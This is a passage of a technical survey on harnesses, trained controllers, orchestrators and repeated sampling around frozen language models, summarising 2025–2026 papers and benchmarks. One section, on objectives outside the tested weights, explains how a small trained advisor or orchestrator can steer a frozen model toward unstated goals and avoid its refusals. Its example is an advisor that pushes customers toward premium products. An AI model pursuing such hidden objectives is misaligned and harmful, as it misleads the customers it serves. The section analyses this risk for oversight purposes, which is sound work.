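A controller can also adjust the harness without writing advice. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) describes a controller that picks one of three options for each of six settings, which are prompt style, tools, memory, planning, verification and the maximum number of steps. This gives 729 (3⁶) possible configurations. The reward adds points for success and for following policy, and subtracts points for unsupported claims, tokens and delay. Such a controller is easy to audit because a person can review every configuration in advance and trace a bad result to a named setting.

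The controller did not learn well, however. On a set of customer-record tasks with Anthropic's Haiku model, one fixed configuration with a DSPy-tuned prompt succeeded 96% of the time. Two kinds of trained controller reached 60% and 62%, no better than picking configurations at random (64%). When the attempts per run were increased from 60 to 300, the controllers still reached only 61% to 65%. Paul blames the number of options, since a controller that starts with no preferences has to learn which of 729 work well from a few hundred attempts at most. With a small Qwen model, the controllers beat the fixed prompt on the same tasks, but on just 25 attempts each. The whole study cost $7.62, so a longer one would be affordable.

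Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, made the problem easier by giving the controller only seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. They also trained it entirely on recorded runs. If a run scored G and the average for the same task was Ḡ, its decisions received the weight

$$w = e^{(G-\bar{G})/\beta}$$

where β sets how strongly good runs outweigh bad ones. The controller thus learns to imitate the better runs, but it cannot discover a strategy that none of them used. Only the final score counts. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for checking, for example, can make needless checks part of the best policy.

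Scores rose from 33.7% to 51.9% on retail customer service, from 41.5% to 54.7% on database questions and from 71.2% to 81.2% on coding. On five other kinds of task, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +2.6 points. The coding gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grading gave some credit for testing and checking in themselves. On research questions, the trained controller submitted too early in an additional 25% of runs.

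*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its controller much more freedom. The controller, a nine-billion-parameter "engineer", reads an agent's failures from a batch of tasks and writes a code patch for the harness. The patch can act when a task starts, before the model chooses an action, after it chooses but before the action takes effect, and after the result comes back. The frozen agent then repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had passed, and the change in its average score is the engineer's reward.

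Meta-Harness and similar searches use feedback to improve the harness, but they don't train the model that proposes the changes. Training that model, called the engineer here, clearly helped. A frozen Qwen3.5-9B agent succeeded on 44.3% of shopping, household and database tasks without a patch, 48.8% with patches from the best frontier model, and 53.6% with patches from the trained engineer. The frontier models couldn't test their patches, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would do in a full search.

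The gains carried over to new tasks and new models. Patches written from ten failures per benchmark raised success by 8.9 points on 1,270 other tasks. The engineer also wrote patches for 20 models it had not been trained with, and all 20 improved, by 7 points on average. Much of the benefit came from code that corrects or blocks an action after the model has chosen it. Disabling that code lowered success by 3.9 points.

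It is less certain whether trained controllers are worth the effort outside research. In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the work on these controllers as evidence that training around a frozen model is feasible. But they find that it does not yet show a benefit in the business deployments they study, where annotation, review and running costs also matter.

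### Steering a model while it reasons

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a controller with four billion weights intervenes at every step of this reasoning. The controller receives the reasoning so far and the remaining share of a token budget. It chooses one of seven strategies, such as exploring an alternative, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check. The frozen model continues from there.

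Let b be the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the model has overspent. Apart from a small grace margin, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1+\alpha\min(b,0) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With α set to 0.5, a correct answer that overspends by 40% earns 0.8, and a wrong answer that leaves 40% unspent earns −0.2. Without the second penalty, the controller could avoid overspending by giving up early on hard problems.

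The controller was trained only on mathematics, with a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model as the reasoner. It raised that model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 51.3% to 60.0% with 37% fewer tokens. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9% to 46.8% with about half the tokens, but accuracy on the easier MATH-500 fell from 92.6% to 85.2%. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger reasoner, the controller saved 20% to 37% of the tokens and lost up to 2.7 points of accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that the DeepSeek models' wrong attempts at the science questions tended to be long and confused, which gave the controller something to correct. They tested no reasoner larger than eight billion weights, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would gain anything.

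This kind of control needs more access than an advisor does, because the controller must write inside the model's reasoning. A service that only accepts messages and returns finished replies does not allow that.

*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) instead describes training the main model with many different controllers, so that it works better with new ones. This changes W, and a developer who did it before release could include the resulting model in its safety tests.

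### Directing several models at once

An orchestrator is a controller that divides work among several models. The best-known example is Orchestrator-8B, which Su, Diao and colleagues trained at NVIDIA from the open-weight Qwen3-8B (*ToolOrchestra*, 2025). It can call a search engine, a code interpreter, specialized mathematics and coding models, and general models including GPT-5. It works for up to 50 turns, and in each turn it reasons about the task, calls one of these tools and reads the result.

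The orchestrator earns a reward only if it solves the task. The reward is a sum of correctness, low cost, speed and use of particular tools, weighted to represent the user's stated preferences. The available tools and their prices varied during training so that the orchestrator would not depend on a fixed set.

Su and colleagues compared it with other systems on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), FRAMES (factual questions) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require tool calls). The costs are averages over the first two benchmarks.

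| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 directing the other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B directing them | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |

GPT-5 did badly as an orchestrator because it kept handing work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B scored only 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with basic tools, and most of its gain came from being able to call stronger models. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is small, and it may not exist on τ²-Bench, where OpenAI reports a GPT-5 score of 84.2% that Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

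In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-weight model that plans all the work in advance. For each of up to five steps, it writes an instruction, picks one of seven models to carry it out, and specifies which earlier results that model may see. It averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed. Early in training, its plans simply divided the work. Later plans included separate planners and checkers, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the plan's format.

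These orchestrators need little training data. Nielsen and colleagues used 960 problems, and *SciOrch* (2026) describes training an orchestrator on 176 questions to direct 16 commercial models. But an orchestrator can be too small. In early trials for *SciOrch*, a version with four billion weights could not produce valid plans, so the researchers settled on eight billion.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) divides an orchestrator's job into deciding when to start another agent, which agent to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. As of May 2026, none of the methods it covers explicitly trained the decision to stop. The early submissions in Yi and Song's experiment suggest this decision is easy to get wrong.

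### An objective outside the tested weights

In all these systems, training puts the scorer's objective into the weights of the small model, which the frozen model's developer did not test. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 cover neither Orchestrator-8B nor the reward used to train it. Any tests of Qwen3-8B came before it was trained to become Orchestrator-8B.

That training is also very small by regulatory standards. Su and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the advisor experiments mostly used eight, and *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports using one per run. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used in training. Even 16 of them running at that rate for a month would perform only about 4 × 10²² operations, or 1/240 of the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. This estimate excludes the earlier training of the small model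 itself and the work that the frozen models do on their providers' computers.

A trained controller is harder to inspect than a searched prompt because what it has learned is stored in numerical weights. Its advice is usually in plain language, so an auditor with access to the logs can read every message. But a single message, such as a recommendation to keep a review short, reveals very little, so the auditor would have to compare many to work out the pattern behind them.

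Training a controller does not change the fixed model's weights, W, so the model responds to any given input just as it did when its developer tested it. If the controller forwards a request that the model recognizes as harmful, the model can still refuse. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, which can directly weaken the model's tendency to refuse, but it does not make the concerns above negligible.

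However, a model refuses only when a request looks wrong, and many unwanted objectives can be pursued without such a request. Suppose a shop trains an advisor for its customer-service assistant, with sales as the reward. The advisor might learn to tell the assistant to mention the premium version first or leave out a cheaper alternative. This advice would look like ordinary business guidance, so the assistant would have little reason to refuse it, even if many customers ended up with products they didn't need. The review experiment supports part of this scenario by showing that an advisor can learn an unstated goal from scores alone and get a frontier model to follow it.

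Orchestration weakens the protection further. A model that receives one step of a plan can evaluate only that step. In Nielsen and colleagues' system, for instance, the controller determines how much of the earlier work each model receives.

Refusal also matters less when the harness can change an action after the model has chosen it, as the patches in Shao and colleagues' system can. The patches were built to correct mistakes in shopping and household tasks, but the same mechanism can block a dangerous action that the model failed to refuse. The reward determines which actions the patches learn to change.

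## Repeated attempts, checking, and the limits a fixed model sets

A frozen model rarely gives the same answer twice, because the software around it usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. So a model that fails a task may succeed on another try, and many harnesses make use of this. Goemans and colleagues note that more computation at answer time can, within limits, make up for less computation in training.

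Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt (p = 0.05), it will solve the task at least once in 50 attempts (k = 50) about 92% of the time, because the probability that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Researchers call the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts its coverage.

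### A checker that makes mistakes

Coverage is only useful if something can pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 50 attempts contain 2.5 right answers and 47.5 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 2.25 of the right ones and about 2.4 of the wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong ones, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer is right is

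$$\frac{ap}{ap+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.95}\approx 0.49$$

Because the number of attempts does not appear in this formula, a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something will be right about half the time, whether its limit is 50 attempts or 50,000. The checker now limits accuracy. If it accepted every right answer, accuracy would rise only to 51%, but cutting the share of wrong answers it accepts from 5% to 0.5% would raise accuracy to 90%. Running the same check twice helps only if its mistakes are random, and a set of software tests that misses a bug will usually miss it every time.

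The same checker also works much better for a strong model. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the answers the checker accepts are right, compared with only 15% if the model is right 1% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in real programs, with an additional disadvantage for weak models. They used the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks as the checker, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When they also subtracted points for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though they did not penalize extra attempts. Problems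 that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong.

Formal proofs are an exception because a proof-checking program rejects wrong proofs, so extra attempts never lower the quality of what it accepts. This reliability matters most on hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, reports that on some problems, 1% or less of a model's attempts are correct. Picking the most common answer would usually miss the correct ones.

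### Checking each step of a long task

Errors build up quickly in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a reliable checker examines each step and the model can try it up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand. The model then completes the task with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

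This also adds few model calls. The model needs an average of 1.11 tries per step, so a run takes about 22 calls instead of 20. Getting to 98% by repeating the whole chain would take about 30 complete runs, or 600 calls, and a reliable check of the final result. But the step checker has to be good, because with the imperfect checker from the previous example, the chain succeeds only about 78% of the time.

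*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system sampled at least three responses for each move and kept sampling until one move had enough votes. It finished without a mistake. Voting could replace a checker here because the right move won the vote at every step. A few moves took notably more rounds of voting, so the model was not equally reliable on every move. Most work doesn't divide into steps this small.

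### Why independence fails in practice

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, regardless of the others. Repeated samples from a model are independent in that each is a separate random draw, but p differs from task to task, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model succeeds on half its attempts at a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, as before, but 50 attempts at each task will solve about 10% of the tasks, rather than the 92% expected if p were 5% for every task.

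*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in an experiment with rough numerical estimates from 15 models. When one model answered a question repeatedly, the random deviations from its own average were almost uncorrelated. However, different models' average errors on the same questions had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Taking more samples therefore averages out the random error but leaves most of the shared error.

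Results from current frontier models show how much this matters. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven coding agents 250 pieces of real software with security flaws planted in them. The agents had to find and repair the flaws without being told what they were or where to find them. Each agent made four attempts per task. The last column gives the coverage the formula would predict if every attempt on every task had the same chance of success.

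| Model | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in four | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | 88.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four attempts on 132 tasks and none on 52, so retrying made a difference on only 66 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was less consistent and gained more from retries. It solved slightly more tasks in four tries, at an average of $0.04 per attempt, than GPT-6 Astra did at $3.87 per attempt.

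Mixing models from different developers extended coverage further. The three leading agents solved 198, 197 and 193 tasks individually and 226 between them, though 20 tasks were solved by none of the eleven agents. To benefit from this, a system needs a test that recognizes a successful repair. Without one, it has to rely on something like a vote, and mistakes that the models share become a serious problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

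It is unclear how much choosing unrelated models would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap in errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between accurate models. The estimation experiment found no clear difference between related and unrelated models.

### The argument for a final ceiling

Even when repeated attempts stop solving new tasks, the harness might still improve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), a paper on coding agents from the software company OnCorps, examines how far this can go when a frozen model keeps revising its own work. Its central idea is the set of reachable edits, meaning all the changes an agent could make with its current model, tools, tests and instructions.

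Let V₀ be the quality of the first draft, B the highest quality the agent can reach, and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \;\le\; B-V_0$$

If a draft starts at 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1, at most 60 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, so the gains must shrink toward zero. Quality would eventually pass any ceiling if every round added more than some fixed positive amount, but that would require the set of reachable edits to keep growing. A growing set would not guarantee such gains, because each round could still add less than the one before.

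Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that a rewritten harness can enlarge the set without changing the weights. In their example, an agent is stuck on a test that sometimes fails for no clear reason. It writes a small script that isolates the problem and keeps the script for later rounds. The agent can then confirm repairs that it previously had no way to check.

They also suppose that the frozen weights W set a final limit, V*(W), which no harness the model could build would exceed. If so, a frozen model must eventually level off, but it may make sudden gains before then. They conclude that auditors should track changes to the harness as well as to the weights.

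The paper proves the inequality and its consequences, and checks the algebra in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The enlarging effect of a new harness and the final limit are openly stated but untested assumptions. The proof also takes for granted that each round improves the draft on average.

The argument has two weaknesses that computer checking cannot address. First, gains on any score with a maximum must shrink whether or not the set of reachable edits grows, so a flattening benchmark curve cannot be used to tell whether that set is growing. Second, the limit V*(W) covers only harnesses that the frozen model could build itself. A stronger model may build a better one, as Opus 4.7 did for GPT-5.4-mini in Qian and colleagues' experiments.

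They also prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's ceiling but cannot exceed it. They had expected to prove that a group could do better, but the Lean check turned up a counterexample. The "ceiling" here is the highest quality an agent achieves on any task, not the number of tasks it solves, so the theorem does not rule out gains from combining agents. Two agents that each solve a different half of the tasks perfectly have the same ceiling, but together they solve every task. The 28 extra tasks that the three leading agents solved in CWE-bench are therefore consistent with the theorem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues advise preferring a better model over a combination of agents partly because of this theorem, but it gives little reason to do so.

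### What happened on 55 coding tasks

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on 55 reported bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the bug-fixing benchmark. Each model had four rounds to fix each bug. In later rounds, the agent received its previous code changes, those changes plus a list of the tests that still failed, or no information about its previous attempt. They ran each combination of bug, model and feedback five times, for 1,650 runs in total.

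Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. When every test had to pass, Sonnet solved 71% to 75% and Haiku 29% to 38%. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The researchers estimate they would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks.

The gain in the best score so far, averaged over all tasks, fell from round to round:

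| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The theory predicts this shape, but either of two simpler effects could make the average gain fall without any fixed limit on what the agent can reach. The program stopped working on a task once it passed, so every solved task counted as a gain of zero in later rounds. The tasks that remained were also the harder ones.

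The runs also tended to fail on the same tasks. If each of the 30 combinations of model, feedback and repetition had one vote, a majority vote would fail on 42% of the tasks, because at least half of the runs failed on 23 of the 55. On at least one task, all 30 failed. The 42% partly reflects the mixture of a strong and a weak model, since there were only eight tasks on which at least half of the 15 Sonnet runs failed. But voting barely helped even among the Sonnet runs, with a failure rate of 14.5% for the vote and an average of 14.7% for a single run. If the Sonnet runs had failed independently and at the same rate on every task, the vote would have failed on about one task in 2,000.

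The researchers examined 401 sessions in which developers at a software company programmed with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on. In a fitted model, each change was about 0.77 times the size of the previous one. Human programmers showed a similar decline, with a factor of 0.86, in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools were in use. People tend to make large changes first and then polish them, so the decline in the AI sessions is not evidence that a fixed model's limits caused it.

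A more specific prediction also failed. If a stronger model can produce better edits, more of its code should survive to the end of a session, but the researchers' rough measure of survival was about 0.55 for both Opus and Sonnet. Developers chose which model to use for each job, though, so the stronger one may have received harder work.

### Can a new harness reach new tasks?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that could test their main assumption, but they did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and give it four harnesses in turn:

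1. No tools.
2. The ability to run tests.
3. The ability to search the code as well.
4. The ability to write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every round would run to the end, even after a task had passed. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage over many attempts. If coverage leveled off at a higher point with each richer harness, that would support the claim that a harness can extend what a frozen model can do. Coverage should level off and stay there with the first three harnesses, while only the fourth could raise that level during a run. If coverage were the same for all four, testing the model alone would miss nothing in these cases.

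In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to improve harnesses around frozen models, then compared the old and new versions over as many as 128 attempts per task. Most of the improvement came from solving the same tasks more often. On 100 questions about criminal charges, the new harness raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, the model solved 53 questions in the old harness and 56 in the new one, where it solved seven it had previously missed and missed four it had previously solved. The larger GPT-OSS-120B solved 60 in the old harness, although the smaller model had beaten it by 16 points on a single attempt.

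The results were different where a harness could fetch new information. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness repeated the original question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the page on George Litto, which contained the answer. The new harness searched for a name it had just found. It reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. This clearly illustrates what Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, since the same model could now solve a question it could not solve before.

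Such cases were too rare to change the overall results on hard questions much. On the hardest group in the same benchmark, the model solved 70.7% of questions within 128 attempts with the old harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with the new ones. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, solved 78.0% with the old harness. The new harnesses helped more on the hard tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated consumer apps, where coverage rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%.

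These comparisons cannot fully distinguish a task the model could never solve from one it solves very rarely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt would still fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time. Kim and colleagues also compared finished harnesses, so they did not test the case that most worries Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, in which an agent extends its own tools during a run.

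Older evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *ReCreate* (2026), five open-source harnesses around GPT-4o together solved 184 of 300 software bugs, while the best one alone solved 147. Running the best harness five times would probably also have solved more than 147, so some of the 37 extra bugs may reflect luck. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

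### What a single call cannot compute

A mathematical result shows more directly how a harness can add something a single call lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) considers the problem of deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another, such as two junctions on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to answer whether a street leads directly from one junction to another, which it can look up on the map. The harness keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, uses the model to find which others are one street away, and adds them to the list. It repeats this until there is nothing new to add, then checks whether the destination is on the list. For N junctions, this takes at most N² questions to the model.

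Without the harness, the model has to work out the answer from the whole map. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The street problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which roughly covers problems that a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed correctly. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, but no one has proved it. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve the street problem for every map in a single pass.

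Gai and colleagues show that a short chain of reasoning doesn't change this. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible chains that a fixed-depth circuit could check them all at once, so writing one adds no real power. For an input of a million symbols, though, that logarithm is only about 20, and current reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens. The theorem does not cover chains that long, which can carry out much more complex computations. The theorem also concerns maps of unlimited size, and a model with enough layers could handle any particular size.

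In this example, the harness performs nearly all of the task, and an ordinary program could do the model's part, so it is hard to describe the limit of the whole system as a property of the weights.

### When longer reasoning or training catches up

Gai and colleagues also tested whether training could give a model the benefit of a harness. They trained small models on two kinds of puzzle and put them inside harnesses that searched for solutions. They then trained "student" models of the same size to imitate complete records of these searches. The students performed much worse than the models in harnesses, and more data or longer training did not close the gap.

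Three changes did help:

- **Larger students.** On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the largest students overtook one of the two harnesses. With the other, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13.
- **Simpler harnesses.** When the harness only deleted the last few symbols after an error and tried again, a student of the same size matched it on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones.
- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, models that had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps did as well without the harness as with it. Those that had learned fewer fell behind.

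Some harnesses had an advantage besides their search procedure. In the arithmetic test, the harness had a perfect check on whether each proposed step was correct. The students were tested without this check, so part of the gap may come from missing information rather than a lack of computing power.

An experiment on competition mathematics avoids this problem because its harness had no outside checker. The harness sampled many separate solutions from Qwen3-1.7B and then had the same model combine them in stages. With 85 calls, it reached 43.6%, compared with about 31% for a single call. Student models of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one response, leveled off near 36%. A four-billion-weight model trained the same way closed the gap. Gai and colleagues trained the students only by imitation, so other methods might have moved more of the benefit into the smaller model.

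Reinforcement learning is one alternative, but it may have a similar limitation. In one comparison in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it mainly made an agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve and added little coverage on harder ones.

A model that has already been trained extensively may also gain less from a simple harness. Gai and colleagues tried the same method of combining solutions with QED-Nano, a four-billion-weight model trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. They found no clear improvement over a single call until they used many more than five to seven calls. Results were clearly better with 40 calls, but a typical record of the process was about 1.4 million tokens long. The model can read at most 262,000 tokens at once, so a student could not have learned from the complete record.

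## How much capability the harness adds in measured tests

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may be very different achievements, so it is hard to compare techniques that help with different things. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

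1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For the third step, Davidson and colleagues, who trained no models themselves, usually searched published results for a larger plain model that the enhanced one had beaten. This gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

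Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but some were expensive to run. LATS, an agent harness, had a gain of more than 10 on a coding benchmark but used about 80 times as much computation per answer.

A 20-fold gain on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the computation, because extra training improves almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. These multiples also make enhancements look more effective on tests where extra training computation helps little. If ten times the computation would add only two points, any enhancement that adds two points counts as a tenfold gain. Many of the enhancements, including Toolformer, also changed the model's weights, so the typical figure does not measure how much a harness improves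 a frozen model.

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the gains from changing the model with the gains from improving the harness. It ran agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web service or repairing a misconfigured server. It first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic harness, which could only run shell commands and Python. The raw pretrained model scored 5%, and the version OpenAI had released by June 2023 scored 30%. METR then kept that version and added tools to the harness for editing files and browsing. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second trained model pick the best. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

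OpenAI's further training thus added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best agent, and METR's own engineering added perhaps a third of that. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has tuned it well for agent work. The comparison probably understates what a harness can add, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and left out several obvious ways of improving the agents.

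Both studies used models that are now long out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step and call tools, so models now have much of what the 2023 enhancements added even without a harness. Comparisons from 2026, which use current models and hold the weights fixed, are better evidence of what a harness adds today.

### Conflicting results in 2026

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three established open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Token use differed far more than the success rate. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, including tokens from failed attempts, while OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times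 as many.

OpenCode took only about 1.2 times as many turns as Goose, so longer runs do not explain the 40-fold gap in token counts. Vats and Golev think each turn carried more text, but they also say the harnesses count tokens differently, which may account for some of the gap. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on how to work. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes some of the usual differences between harnesses.

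Two larger benchmarks found much bigger differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with three models on 350 reported software bugs in eight groups of programming languages, and ran every combination three times. Most of the harnesses were general assistants not designed only for coding. Hermes Agent did best with every model and GenericAgent did worst.

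| Model | GenericAgent | Hermes Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 points |

GenericAgent also cost the least with every model, so part of the gap comes from the other harnesses' higher spending. In an earlier version of the benchmark, changing the harness had an effect of 27.4 points, almost as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) still cites those figures.

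*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks, such as reconciling records or cleaning sales data. It ran each task once per pairing and gave partial credit for each finished part. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

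### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Zheng and colleagues first connected a popular harness, OpenClaw, to their benchmark simply by placing it in the test environment and asking the model to write out its changes as a patch. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the bugs. When they let the model edit the files directly and had a program produce the patch, it solved 71.2%. In the first setup, 69% of the patches could not be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. The model could already fix most of the bugs, but it could not reliably write patches in the required format.

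Qwen3.8-27B had a similar problem in Goose. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs and found 69 calls to tools that did not exist, nearly all attempts to open a file with a "read" command. In Goose, models are meant to open text files through the shell, and other models did so. Qwen made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a read command. Better models' performance also varied less from one harness to another, perhaps because they recover from this kind of mismatch more easily.

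The same paper can report a large gain and a small one, depending on the baseline. In the optimization experiments described earlier, Luo and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B from 17.5% with a single call to 67.0% in their loop, a gain of 49.5 points. Their loop beat the best competing harness by only 4 to 9 points on the two models they compared. The larger gain is suspicious because the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 58.0% with a single call, so something other than a lack of ability must have held the larger model back.

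A working harness can raise a model's score by tens of points compared with a broken connection, a mismatched tool or a single unaided call. The choice between two good harnesses usually matters much less, and noise is the main difficulty in measuring the difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this noise by running the same model in the same harness twice. They tested seven models on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line.

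On the 45 hardest bugs, rerunning the same system typically changed 13% of the outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was best overall. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 in every run, whichever harness it used. On a larger set of 445 bugs, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

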